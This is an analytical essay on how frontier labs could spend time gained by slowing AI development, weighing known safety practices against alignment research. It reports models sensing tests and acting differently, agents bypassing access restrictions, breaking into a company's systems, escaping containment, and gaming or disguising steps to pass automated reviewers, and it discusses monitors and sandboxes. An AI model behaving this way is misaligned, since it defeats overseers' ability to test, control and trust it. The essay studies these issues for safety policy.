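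Now suppose the lab assigns only five engineers because its managers want the rest to build the next model. The backlog grows by 10 engineer-months every month without the slowdown and by 2.5 with it, so no amount of extra time would be enough. To shrink the backlog even with the slowdown, the lab would have to assign at least eight engineers. If it doesn't want to, someone else has to require it.

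The evidence from 2026 suggests that labs could have adopted most of the missing practices that require few resources sooner, because they had the people and acted within days or weeks once an incident had frightened them. Level 5 security is different, because a lab that sincerely wants it still has to wait for buildings and chips.

A requirement could come from a law, a lab's board or its insurers, but it has to come from someone who can't cancel it when it becomes expensive. Anthropic's pause commitment lasted two years and five months, and the company alone decided when it ended. A rule that covered every frontier lab would also remove most of the competitive penalty that Anthropic gave as its reason for ending the commitment. It would help less where people think the risk is low, since people who think a precaution is pointless tend to comply only on paper. An inspector would therefore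 have to examine the sandbox itself as well as the lab's description of it.

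## What known practices cannot do

Engineers know what a good sandbox does, so an inspector can judge one. But nobody can yet examine a trained model and establish how it will behave in a new situation. People who think progress on safety is limited mainly by what researchers have yet to discover base their argument on this gap.

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), published three days after OpenAI released Astra, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". That leaves room for slower scaling, and for a little more at full speed. It is still a striking admission, because OpenAI sells the results of scaling. But the essay doesn't go entirely against the company's interests, since it also argues for building an automated AI researcher to help with alignment, which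 OpenAI was already doing.

Pachocki distinguishes a model that pursues the goal it is given from one that holds to good principles when its instructions are unclear or someone is trying to mislead it. He considers the second more important in the long run. The difficulty is generalisation, or whether values learned in training still guide the model in situations unlike its training. He says there is no satisfactory theory of this, and he doubts that people can develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Labs therefore have to test and watch their models to see whether those values hold.

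### Tests that models recognise

A behavioural test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in real work. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of real runs but never when it believes it is being tested. In 1,000 test runs, testers will see about 10 cases of misbehaviour if the model recognises half the runs as tests, and none if it recognises them all. In the latter case, they cannot distinguish it from a model that never misbehaves.

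In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that a new kind of training had cut covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model, such as secretly breaking a rule, from 13 percent of test runs to 0.4 percent. But they also found that models often wrote that they were being tested, and that this belief made covert actions less likely, so some of the improvement might disappear in real work. According to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, Apollo later found no serious misalignment in Claude Opus 4.6, but the model showed so much awareness of being tested that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments.

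OpenAI published newer figures with Astra, based on what the models wrote in their reasoning.

| Setting | Model | Runs in which the model showed awareness of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| The same tests and effort | Astra | 41.1% |
| The same tests, maximum effort | Astra | 50.6% |
| OpenAI's simulation of its employees' coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
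| The same simulation | Astra | 9.6% |
| The employees' original tasks | Several models | 0.76% |

In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) says the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that the company released it anyway. But Apollo's verdict concerned only its own short tests, and OpenAI also had other evidence.

More realistic tests can help. OpenAI's simulation starts from real work, and Astra suspected a test there much less often than in Apollo's invented scenarios. An AI judge asked to pick the real record from a pair chose Astra's simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, while guessing would give 50 percent. When OpenAI excluded the tasks on which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still drew about 57 percent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. But this excludes only the suspicions that a model writes down, and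 Astra can do more than earlier models without writing any reasoning.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra may have attacked targets in the UK AI Security Institute's tests only because it suspected they were simulated. Testers still can't simply discard the bad results and keep the good ones, because Mythos 5 assumed that the real internet was simulated too.

### When a model knows more than its overseers

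Even if no model recognised a test, the results would apply only to the models tested. Geoffrey Irving, a former safety researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, was chief scientist of the UK institute before he co-founded Resolution, an alignment research nonprofit. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, he said the leading labs have broadly similar plans, which are to train a model to have a good character, use models to help supervise models, and watch closely for bad behaviour so that they can eliminate it. Irving thinks this could work, but he doesn't think anyone has a strong argument that it will work for systems far more capable than people.

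He expects what he calls a "phase shift" when models become better than the people who supervise them. In training, a person or another model has to judge which answers are good. If the judge can't follow a proof or a plan, a merely convincing answer can earn the same reward as a correct one. Using models to assist the judge may solve this, but then the lab has to know that those models are honest. All the labs' evidence so far comes from models that are still weaker than people in important respects.

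Irving illustrates his distrust of generalisation with a small example from about 2022. His team at DeepMind had a model called Sparrow that was fairly good at answering factual questions without saying anything racist. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it stayed polite when answering questions but readily wrote horribly racist poems.

The example shows how narrowly a model can learn a rule, though it doesn't show that today's models learn as narrowly. Irving accepts that better models probably generalise better, but thinks labs rely on this too much. OpenAI's results support the idea that better models generalise better. The company built one test only after it had finished training Astra. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a warning or an access restriction in 64 percent of runs, and Astra did so in 19 percent. Astra had evidently learned something that carried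 over to unfamiliar situations, but it still failed in nearly one run in five, with the usual product safeguards off.

Labs could correct Sparrow and retrain GPT-5.6 Sol because neither model could stop them. Irving points out that developers can always try again after building a model that is too weak, but may be unable to reverse a sufficiently serious alignment failure. This limits what a lab can learn from fixing problems as they appear, even if it fixes them quickly.

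### Training that weakens good behaviour

According to Pachocki, labs rely on two main kinds of alignment training, each with a known weakness. The first rewards a model during reinforcement learning for following written principles. This can work very well on average, but it depends on how well the training covers the situations the model will meet. The agents that attacked Hugging Face kept to one boundary by not trying to manipulate people into helping them, but they still broke into the company's systems.

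The second kind builds on what a model has already learned from ordinary text, for example by giving it further examples of good character. This can fail when the lab then trains the model on very hard goals. The model may still produce thoughts that sound aligned, but learn to adapt them to justify whatever achieves the goal. Pachocki thinks the recent security incidents involving another company's model were probably an example of this. He doesn't name the model, but his description fits the way Mythos 5 reasoned itself into publishing its malicious package.

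In both cases, a lab's safeguards may have to catch behaviour that its own training has strengthened. Known practices can reduce the problem. A lab can remove impossible tasks from training and seal the sandbox so that escape attempts earn no reward. But it can't remove hard goals, because training on them also makes the model useful. Nobody yet knows how to train a model intensively on hard goals while guaranteeing that it keeps its principles.

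### Dangers that are on nobody's list

In April 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long studied the dangers of superintelligent AI, published a related criticism by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, who were writing for themselves rather than for the institute as a whole. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* examines the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

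One criticism of the labs' safety frameworks is that they list known dangers and prescribe safeguards for them but never estimate the total risk that remains. Such an estimate would have to include the chance that the lab failed to think of a dangerous ability, that its tests missed one, or that its safeguards were inadequate. As an illustration, if each of these failures had a 10 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 27 percent. Perfecting the safeguards alone would reduce that only to 19 percent.

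Collman and colleagues also object that, in their frameworks, the labs tend to treat a test result as the most a model can do. The result is a minimum, since a later user may find a better way to bring out the model's abilities. The frameworks also omit some dangers. Anthropic's framework at the time said that the company did not understand highly persuasive models well enough to include them in its commitments. The three critics think poor understanding of a danger is a reason to assume more risk.

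Labs have since corrected part of this. OpenAI tightened its rules for Astra when it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities, and Anthropic strengthened its protections for Claude Opus 4 for similar reasons. A lab that acts on what it can't rule out is no longer treating the test score as an upper limit. But a lab can do this only for dangers it has thought of. OpenAI's tests of unwanted contact between agents, for example, draw on what it learned from the July attack.

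The demand for a number is hard to meet. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident partly because they have decades of records on how pumps and valves fail. A lab has no such records for systems that nobody has built, so its figure for unknown dangers would be a guess. Collman and colleagues would still prefer an explicit guess, because others could at least criticise it. They expect an honest guess to show that continued scaling is reckless, and a lab that disagrees could respond with its own figure.

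Lifland, replying to Amodei for the AI Futures Project, estimates that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He thinks it probably also requires an international agreement, because America's lead over China is nowhere near that long. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate an agreement. Based on its modelling, his group estimates that Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by only about two months. That figure is very uncertain, and so is how many years the science would take. A discovery could shorten the time, or researchers could spend ten years on methods that fail.

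### What safeguards do whatever a model wants

However, many known practices don't depend on understanding a model's aims. A hardware limit on outgoing data slows the theft of weights by a spy or by the model itself. An agent without a working password can't log in, whatever its aims. A lab that can't tell which models to trust therefore has more reason to build barriers of this kind.

Such barriers work best against harm that is easy to see. OpenAI found that a monitor with no access to Astra's reasoning would probably still catch many kinds of severe misbehaviour, because highly destructive actions are easy to recognise without it. Subtle sabotage is harder to detect. If a model deliberately does poor work on a safety experiment, its actions may look just like an honest mistake. A lab could contain such a model perfectly and still get a false result, which it might then use to decide that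 the next model is safe.

Containment also has to improve as models become more capable. Pachocki expects agents to be able to get into all but the most secure computer systems. A lab can respond by giving its agents less access, but an agent that can't work with code, servers or experiments is of little use to an engineer. Known practices therefore limit damage with the least loss of usefulness where a model needs the least freedom.

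Known practices also help research, because monitoring gives researchers the records they need of what models do in unfamiliar situations. Pachocki describes reading models' reasoning as an extremely important tool for studying how they generalise. The UK institute based its test of out-of-scope attacks on real cases in which models had attacked open-source software projects. Without records of such cases, researchers would lack the failures they most need to study, so working through the backlog is partly research in itself. But Irving's doubt is about models that labs don't yet have, which these records don't cover.

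### Alignment research as routine work

A third reply is that some alignment research no longer depends on inspiration. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe agents that did such research by themselves. Two of the three work at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, and the agents ran on the company's Claude Opus 4.8.

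The researchers chose ten familiar failures, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken belief, obeying instructions hidden in a document, and making claims that a source doesn't support. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. It then trained a small, openly available model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model, and the agents could read one another's results before trying again.

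The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. If a model behaved well on 60 percent of a test before training and 80 percent afterwards, the method closed half the gap to 100. Each failure had three to five such tests, and the overall score was their geometric mean, which multiplies the results together and takes a root. A method that closed half the gap on each of three tests scored 0.5, while one that closed 90 percent on two tests and nothing on the third scored zero, so an agent couldn't score well by improving on only some of the tests. The program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

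The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each one, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further trials still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in most cases they reduced bad behaviour in simulated conversations of one to five turns.

The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, and received ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. This is not a direct comparison, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Each person had up to eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing it fail, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck.

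Cost may matter more than whether agents or people did better. An agent's use of Claude cost about $4 an hour, so running five agents for the full 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips used for training. The researchers paid people $150 an hour, or $1,200 for eight hours. A lab can therefore have agents try more than a hundred ideas for roughly what it would pay one person to try one.

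The agents' work was mostly closer to implementation than discovery. Of their methods for keeping models from giving in to users' beliefs, 98 percent were variations on one published approach, and 95 percent of their methods against power-seeking used one family of training techniques. The agents were very good at finding the version of a known idea that worked for a particular model. That search used to take up researchers' time and may now be becoming ordinary engineering.

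The study's experiment most relevant to later systems had a somewhat weaker model train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After training on only about 2,400 examples, this version scored 65 percent on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released model. This is encouraging, but the two models were close in ability, and the audit covered the same failures Sonnet had been trying to fix.

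The agents also needed supervision. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, agents copied the format of a test into their training data or disguised a forbidden step to get it past the program that reviewed their plans. None of the methods reported in the study came from these attempts. But the researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined one could tamper with the scoring.

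All of this depends on having a test for the failure. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others, and with no test they would have had nothing to optimise for. Chen and colleagues list failures that are unknown or too rare to measure as the first way the approach could break down. They also warn that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and no 30-minute experiment can reveal those. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. The study therefore reduces the research a lab needs to fix a familiar failure, but leaves the objections of Irving and MIRI's three critics largely unanswered.

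### Today's systems and later ones

Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects. The incidents of 2026 mostly support this view, since the labs had left out safeguards that would probably have prevented much of the harm.

Mowshowitz doesn't think this will last. In *Being Against Handoverism*, he discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak for keeping people in charge of very capable AI. Barak would use monitoring and well-aligned AI systems to stay ahead of badly aligned ones and keep those too weak to endanger the world. Barak thinks the current path won't achieve this. The proposal would need a cap on the rate of progress, and he knows of no good way to set or enforce one. Mowshowitz describes the labs' plan as gradually improving current alignment and monitoring methods and hoping for the best.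 He thinks every alternative is worse except not building superintelligent systems.

Better behaviour doesn't necessarily mean less danger, because labs give better models more to do. Astra drew about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's simulation. If employees respond by giving Astra four times as much work as they gave Sol, the number of serious cases doubles. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that, in the field generally, more capable models have also been better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

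Mowshowitz's division between today's systems and later ones is persuasive, but it doesn't specify when the change will come. It will probably come at different times for different kinds of work. People will still be able to check whether a model has deleted a database long after they can no longer check its research plans. A lab could therefore be safe in relying on known practices when a model works on databases, but reckless in relying on them when the same model plans research.

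Some specialists think present methods will be enough for later systems too. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, now puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5–8 percent even if alignment makes no further progress, down from 40–50 percent, though even 5 percent is not a very small chance of extinction.

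These people largely agree about practices. Lifland supports Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. Pachocki wants outside bodies to enforce safety requirements that labs must meet before they continue development. None of them argues that a lab should wait for a better theory before fixing leaks in its sandboxes.

They do disagree about how capable models will soon be. Irving thinks full superintelligence could arrive in two to three years, though he allows it might take 10 to 20. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the dispute over whether AI will soon speed up its own development dramatically. Ramez Naam argues that AI can still automate only short pieces of research and that each further gain takes more resources. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas likewise find diminishing returns to research spending. On the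 other side, METR guessed from Anthropic's internal data that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the recent acceleration in progress there. Outsiders can't check that figure because the data are private. If Naam is right, known practices will cover most of the danger for longer, and researchers will have more time to find practices for the rest.

But a forecast of capabilities can't settle the whole argument. Irving and Amodei were already disagreeing in 2018 or 2019, when both worked at OpenAI. As Irving recalls, Amodei thought that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew. Irving doubted it then and still does. Both now take the prospect of extremely capable AI seriously, so they could agree on when it will arrive and still disagree about whether known methods will control it.

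Labs could get some evidence on that question before the year comes. They could repeat the experiment with Sonnet and Opus, using a much weaker trainer, then have outsiders look for failures the trainer had never been told about. If good behaviour extended to those areas too, Amodei's expectation would be more plausible. If it didn't, the lab would learn that it had reached the limit of its methods while the model was still weak enough to correct.

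## How time gained by a slowdown is spent, and how it could be

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training at least twice. The pauses lasted weeks, far less than the years some specialists want, but they are the best available record of what a frontier lab does when it decides to gain time.

### What the labs did while they paused

In August OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest training run on hold until the 28th. Rodriguez calls this an expensive decision that AI companies almost never make. OpenAI used the time to move work into more isolated environments, and each kind of work could resume once it met the new requirements. OpenAI had not finished the move when the largest run restarted. After the September escape, it also paused training of its most capable models and soon published its guidelines for such runs.

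Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. It halted some cybersecurity evaluations and moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Like OpenAI, it let work resume piece by piece.

According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic's second delay moved pre-training of its next model from November to January because the company had decided that the next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it could then provide. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay. When he announced it, dozens of engineers had already moved from capability work to security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 other employees were following them. Anthropic will wait longer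 if it isn't satisfied with its security by January.

In each case the lab itself judged when the work was good enough. OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors only in November, after both of its pauses had begun. METR had people inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, but the report that followed covered how fast Anthropic's models were improving. METR's embedded team is now better placed to check the current delay because it can see internal systems and its task includes company practices.

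Tech Trenches also complains that Anthropic kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, after Anthropic had decided on the delay. A company can consistently sell finished models while delaying the training of the next one. But each launch needs engineers to test and support it, so the delay probably freed fewer people than slowing the whole business would have.

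The delay does very little to slow AI down. Lifland reports that, in his group's modelling, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic continued the rest of its research. Amodei acknowledges that smaller experiments are continuing and will make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time. The two estimates are compatible because the next model can arrive weeks late while the research behind later models hardly slows.

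The delay looks more useful when measured by the work it allows. A hundred people working for six weeks put in more than 11 person-years, enough to move a good deal of research into secure clusters. Whether the delay was worthwhile therefore depends on what those people finish, and Anthropic has published only part of that, such as its count of repaired security issues.

Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new model for capability research, but it exempts alignment and security work, so those teams can use the model first. In that time they could run seven of the 48-hour automated alignment experiments that Chen and colleagues describe, one after another. Lifland predicts that if Anthropic kept to the rule while AI took over more and more research, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. He calls the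 commitment "non-negligible" and thinks it is also good practice for longer waits.

### What people want to do with more time

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment risks felt to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong.

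This is a reasonable argument about alignment research, but it doesn't apply to most of the implementation backlog. Extra time in 2023 would have helped a lab cut the number of people with access to its weights or start training outside auditors, and neither task required a deceptive model.

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei now names four uses for the time: operational excellence, alignment, interpretability, and testing. Operational excellence means doing the known things well, so it closely matches the backlog. Drake Thomas, the Anthropic employee who wants better interpretability and a science of AI behaviour, has a longer list, which thezvi reprints. Thomas thought the aims in the July letter were fine but a little vague.

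| Use of the time | Who proposes it | Mostly known practice or research | How anyone could tell that it was finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational excellence | Amodei | Known practice | An inspector tries each control |
| Well-funded outside auditors with plenty of experience | Thomas | Known practice, but people need training | Auditors have completed several full audits at each lab |
| Thorough investigation of individual incidents, with outside audits | Thomas | Known practice | An outsider has confirmed the cause of each serious incident |
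| Preparing society for biological attacks | Thomas | Known practice, largely outside the labs | Exercises show how fast a country can respond |
| Testing | Amodei | Both | Testers have had the agreed time, though good tests may not exist |
| Much stronger ways of controlling AI systems | Thomas | Both | Red-teamers fail to get around them |
| Automating alignment research | Thomas | Both | Known failures become rarer, but unknown ones may remain |
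| Interpretability | Amodei and Thomas | Research | No agreed finishing point |
| A science of how AI behaviour develops | Thomas | Research | No agreed finishing point |

Thomas also wants to work on how society should govern superintelligence, and to put a lot of AI labour into ambitious alignment projects. His list focuses more on research than the July letter did, which fits his view of the danger. He puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40 percent, but warns that the number is very approximate and changes from day to day.

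The AI Futures Project, Lifland's group, has set out several rules that could slow development or direct more effort to safety. One would require each lab to spend a minimum share of its computing power on alignment and safety. Another would require a lab to make a safety case before continuing development. thezvi likes the safety case best, although it is harder to implement, and thinks a minimum share could complement it.

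A minimum share for safety does not by itself slow anything down. If a lab with 100,000 chips must use 20 percent of them for safety, it has 80,000 left for everything else. When it doubles its chips, it has 160,000 left, so capability work can double as well. It is also hard to define what counts as safety work, as thezvi notes. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, and a lab short of its 20 percent would be tempted to count all of it. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power but reportedly gave it a small fraction of that, which suggests that someone outside the lab would need to check how it uses its chips.

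Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that labs may use for AI research and development, and thinks requiring safety cases is not the right way to set the pace at present. A cap doesn't require judging whether a particular model is safe, so it needs less agreement about risk. But it also gives a lab no direct reason to repair its sandbox, because the cap is the same whether or not the sandbox leaks.

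### A worked example

How much of the time should go to known practices depends on how much risk they can remove and how fast. Suppose a lab faces 100 units of risk, of which known practices can remove 50 and research can remove the other 50. Putting all its effort into practices would halve the first 50 every 3 months, leaving 50 × ½^(*t*/3) of those units after *t* months. Putting all its effort into research would instead halve the second 50 every 24 months, leaving 50 × ½^(*t*/24) of those units.

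These numbers are invented, but the difference in speed roughly matches what happened in 2026, when OpenAI isolated much of its research within weeks while nobody could say when there would be a theory of how models generalise.

Three months spent on practices removes 25 units of risk, compared with about 4 for research, so the lab should begin with practices. The next three months on practices removes another 12.5 units, and the three after that 6.25. After nine months, an extra day on either practices or research removes the same amount of risk. From then on, the lab should spend one-ninth of its effort on practices and eight-ninths on research, which keeps the two equally worthwhile.

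| How the lab divides its effort | Risk left after 3 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practices only | 75 | 53 | 50 |
| Research only | 96 | 85 | 75 |
| Half on each throughout | 83 | 55 | 38 |
| Practices for 9 months, then one-ninth on practices and the rest on research | 75 | 52 | 38 |

Over two years, splitting time evenly between the two kinds of work from the start does almost as well as the best plan. The order mainly affects the risk people face in the meantime, which falls faster if the lab adopts practices first. Leaving out either kind of work is a much bigger mistake than getting the order wrong.

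Now suppose that known practices can remove only 10 units and research can remove the other 90. Three months of work on practices removes 5 units, while three months of research removes 7.5. The lab should therefore start with about four months of research, then again give one-ninth of its effort to practices. After two years, 54 units remain instead of 38.

A similar difference divides people over Anthropic. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi writes that someone who thinks safety mainly takes operational excellence and caring about the future will see some poor operations that Anthropic could fix. If the problems go well beyond that, "things look rather grim for everyone".

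But the example also suggests that the two sides can agree about what to do first. At these speeds, the lab should start with practices if they can remove more than about 11 of the 100 units of risk. Even a pessimist who thinks they can remove only 15 should spend the first six weeks on them. The speeds matter too, not just the division of risk. If AI agents doubled the pace of research, so that research halved its share of the risk every 12 months, the lab in the first example should start splitting its effort between practices and research after six months instead of nine.

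The disagreement matters more for how long a slowdown should last. In the first example, Amodei's extra year or two would remove about half to three-fifths of the risk, which fits his claim that the extra time could greatly reduce the danger. Reducing the risk to 10 units would take more than six years, or about seven and a half if known practices can remove only 10 units. Even someone who believes in known practices would therefore need a long slowdown to make the risk very small, unless those practices can remove nearly all of it or research goes much faster.

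### Different people and different calendars

The example treats effort as a single pool that a lab can use for either kind of work. But a network engineer can't easily take over an interpretability project, and an interpretability researcher may be no help with firewalls, so much of the work can go on at the same time. With a full team for each kind, the lab would get down to 38 units in one year rather than two years, because twice as many people would be working.

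The extra people can come from capability work. Anthropic staffed its security projects this way and did not have to close an alignment team. While a lab still has hundreds of people making models more capable, the choice between practices and research matters less than how many of those people it moves to either. Practices and research do compete for chips and senior staff's attention, so the example is more accurate for those resources.

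Research also needs unbroken time. An experiment that follows a model's behaviour through a year of successive training runs takes a year, however many researchers work on it. If a lab has a two-year slowdown and leaves all research until the tenth month, a project that needs 18 months can't finish in time. Secure buildings and chips that take years to deliver would also arrive too late if the lab put off ordering them. A sensible lab would therefore start the slowest projects on the first day, even on a small scale, and put most of its remaining effort into practices it can finish within months.

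Short, uncertain pauses are poorly suited to this kind of research. A lab is unlikely to hire a team for a three-year project because of a six-week delay that may not be extended. An engineer closing network paths loses little if the pause ends early, because the closed paths stay closed until someone changes the system. This is another reason to expect brief slowdowns to produce mainly implementation, as they did in 2026.

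### Whether implementation needs a slowdown

A lab could carry out many known practices without slowing at all. Checking that a sandbox has no internet connection takes minutes, and Anthropic, which raised $81 billion on the stock market in November, can afford to hire security engineers while it trains its next model. Fist and Khan argue more broadly, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that with the right preparation it might be possible to manage the risks of automated AI research while AI improves and spreads faster than it does today. They also note that slower progress delays cures and sacrifices other benefits.

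The reply is that the backlog keeps growing. Samuel Hammond argues that ordinary human delays used to leave gaps between models, which gave researchers time to examine new abilities, design better tests and strengthen their systems. Those gaps are shrinking. According to Tech Trenches' summary, METR's November report found that capability on well-specified tasks at Anthropic was improving about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). Hammond extrapolated the trend in release dates to roughly one new frontier model a day by January 2027, though he doubted that daily releases would make sense.

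The worked example can include this growth. Let each new model add 5 units of risk that practices can remove, perhaps because it can escape from sandboxes that held the last one. A lab that had worked its way down to 6.25 units is then back at 11.25, and needs about two and a half months of full effort to return to where it was. How much time is left for research depends on when the next model comes:

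- With a new model every six months, the lab has about three and a half months for research before the next one arrives, or nearly seven months a year.
- With one every three months, it has about two weeks, or less than two months a year.
- With one every month, it never catches up, and research never gets its turn.

In this example, halving the rate of new models nearly quadruples the time for research, so a slowdown may help research most by reducing the routine safety work that each year brings. The same calculation offers a rough answer to the problem raised in *Being Against Handoverism* that nobody knows how to cap the rate of progress. A lab could at least agree not to train a more capable model until it has finished the routine safety work that the last one added. That rule would limit the pace, though not necessarily to a safe one, because it doesn't account for the risk that only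 research can remove.

The reply is weaker for practices that keep working as models improve. A hardware limit on outgoing data needs less revision for each new model than a monitor that has to understand what the model is planning. If a lab built more barriers like the hardware limit, each new model would add less to its backlog, and the lab could move faster at the same level of risk. Fist and Khan's optimism is most plausible where such barriers are available. They still want the US government to take inexpensive steps now so that it could slow automated AI research later if the risks proved serious.

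The objection is right about practices that take little work, and a lab that won't check its own network without a slowdown has a problem that more time won't solve. Slower progress makes a real difference for larger engineering projects and for anything that has to keep up with the models, but only if the lab moves people to the work, because labs in 2026 lacked the will more often than the staff.

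### A set period or a list of conditions

A slowdown can last for a set time, or until the lab has met certain conditions. Anthropic's 14-day wait has a set length. So does the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants in law, although an agency could extend it substantially. In OpenAI's August pause, each kind of work stayed on hold until it met the company's new requirements. Anthropic's delay to January combines the two approaches, lasting at least six weeks and longer if the work isn't good enough.

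A set period is easy to understand and fairly easy to check. An evaluator with access to a lab's job records can see whether anyone used a new model for capability research on day 9. Rivals can also plan around a set period, so they can more easily agree to the same wait. But nobody knows how long the work will take. If moving research into secure clusters is equally likely to take one month, three or eight, a three-month pause ends too early in a third of cases and holds the lab back two months longer than needed in another third.

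Under a fixed three-month pause, a lab that does nothing may resume training on the same day as one that has repaired everything. If the pause ends only when the repairs are complete, a lab can usually resume sooner by assigning more engineers to them, so the people who most want to train the next model have a reason to help with security.

The same incentive gives a lab a reason to declare the work finished. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic's delay lasts until Anthropic is satisfied, and that Anthropic decides what "satisfied" means. Requiring a risk report isn't enough to prevent this. thezvi writes that he doesn't know how to specify one that xAI or Meta would find at all difficult to game, and he thinks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could game one too. Lifland writes that decisions to block a model will involve contested judgements, given the present state of risk assessment. He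 still supports giving the government the power to block models, because he trusts the companies less.

A condition can also release a lab from a commitment for reasons unrelated to safety. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Tech Trenches describes an earlier Anthropic pledge that applied only if every rival slowed as well. Such clauses protect a company from falling behind because it alone is cautious, but they also let one careless competitor free every lab that has one.

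Conditions work best when an inspector can test them directly. Before a lab starts its next large training run, for example, outside specialists could spend two weeks trying to reach the internet from the training environment. They could also check the records to confirm that a monitor covered every run in which a model used tools, and count the people able to copy the weights. The lab would start the training run once it passed. It would need to repeat the tests for each more capable model, which may be able to escape a sandbox that contained the previous one.

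No such list exists for the research. Lifland wants to prevent the development of AI that could threaten humanity's existence until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. Nobody can estimate when that condition will be met, and specialists would disagree about whether it had been. For research, a fixed minimum period, ideally several years, is more practical because it lets teams plan long projects. Whether to extend it could be decided in a review at the end.

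The time available also depends on rivals. The Indian Express reports that Amodei thinks American companies should not slow down alone if Chinese labs are free to keep advancing, and that he wants to widen the American lead over the next three to five years to leave more room for negotiation. If the lead is now six to 12 months, it might be long enough for most of the known practices in the worked example, which take nine months, but it is much too short for the research. This may be the best argument for treating known practices and research separately, because American labs could finish much of the backlog within their present lead, while a long slowdown for research would probably need China's agreement.

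In August, Geoffrey Irving argued that the situation was dangerous enough for any one lab to stop capability research without waiting for its American rivals, and that doing so would make it easier for others to stop. thezvi did not agree at that point, but wrote that he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier. Events in the autumn partly fit Irving's second claim. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators, but did not respond to the six-week delay with one of its own. On the same day, it published a statement supporting limits on superintelligence, which Tech Trenches faults for having no numeric threshold, timeline or means of enforcement.

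An agreement between countries would also be hard to verify from a distance. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares a limit on AI's self-improvement with arms control. The 1963 test ban treaty covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which other countries could detect from afar, but left out underground tests, which they could not. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. An inspector inside could tell the difference, so any slowdown that depends on what a lab does with its chips will need people on site.

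A law could require all this, but probably not soon. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog estimates that an enforceable rule takes four to six years from the start of the process, because a new agency needs money and staff before it can write rules. This is only one person's estimate, and Congress might move faster after a disaster. Amodei also expects legislation to be slow. In the meantime, he wants companies to set standards together and embedded evaluators to check that the companies follow them.

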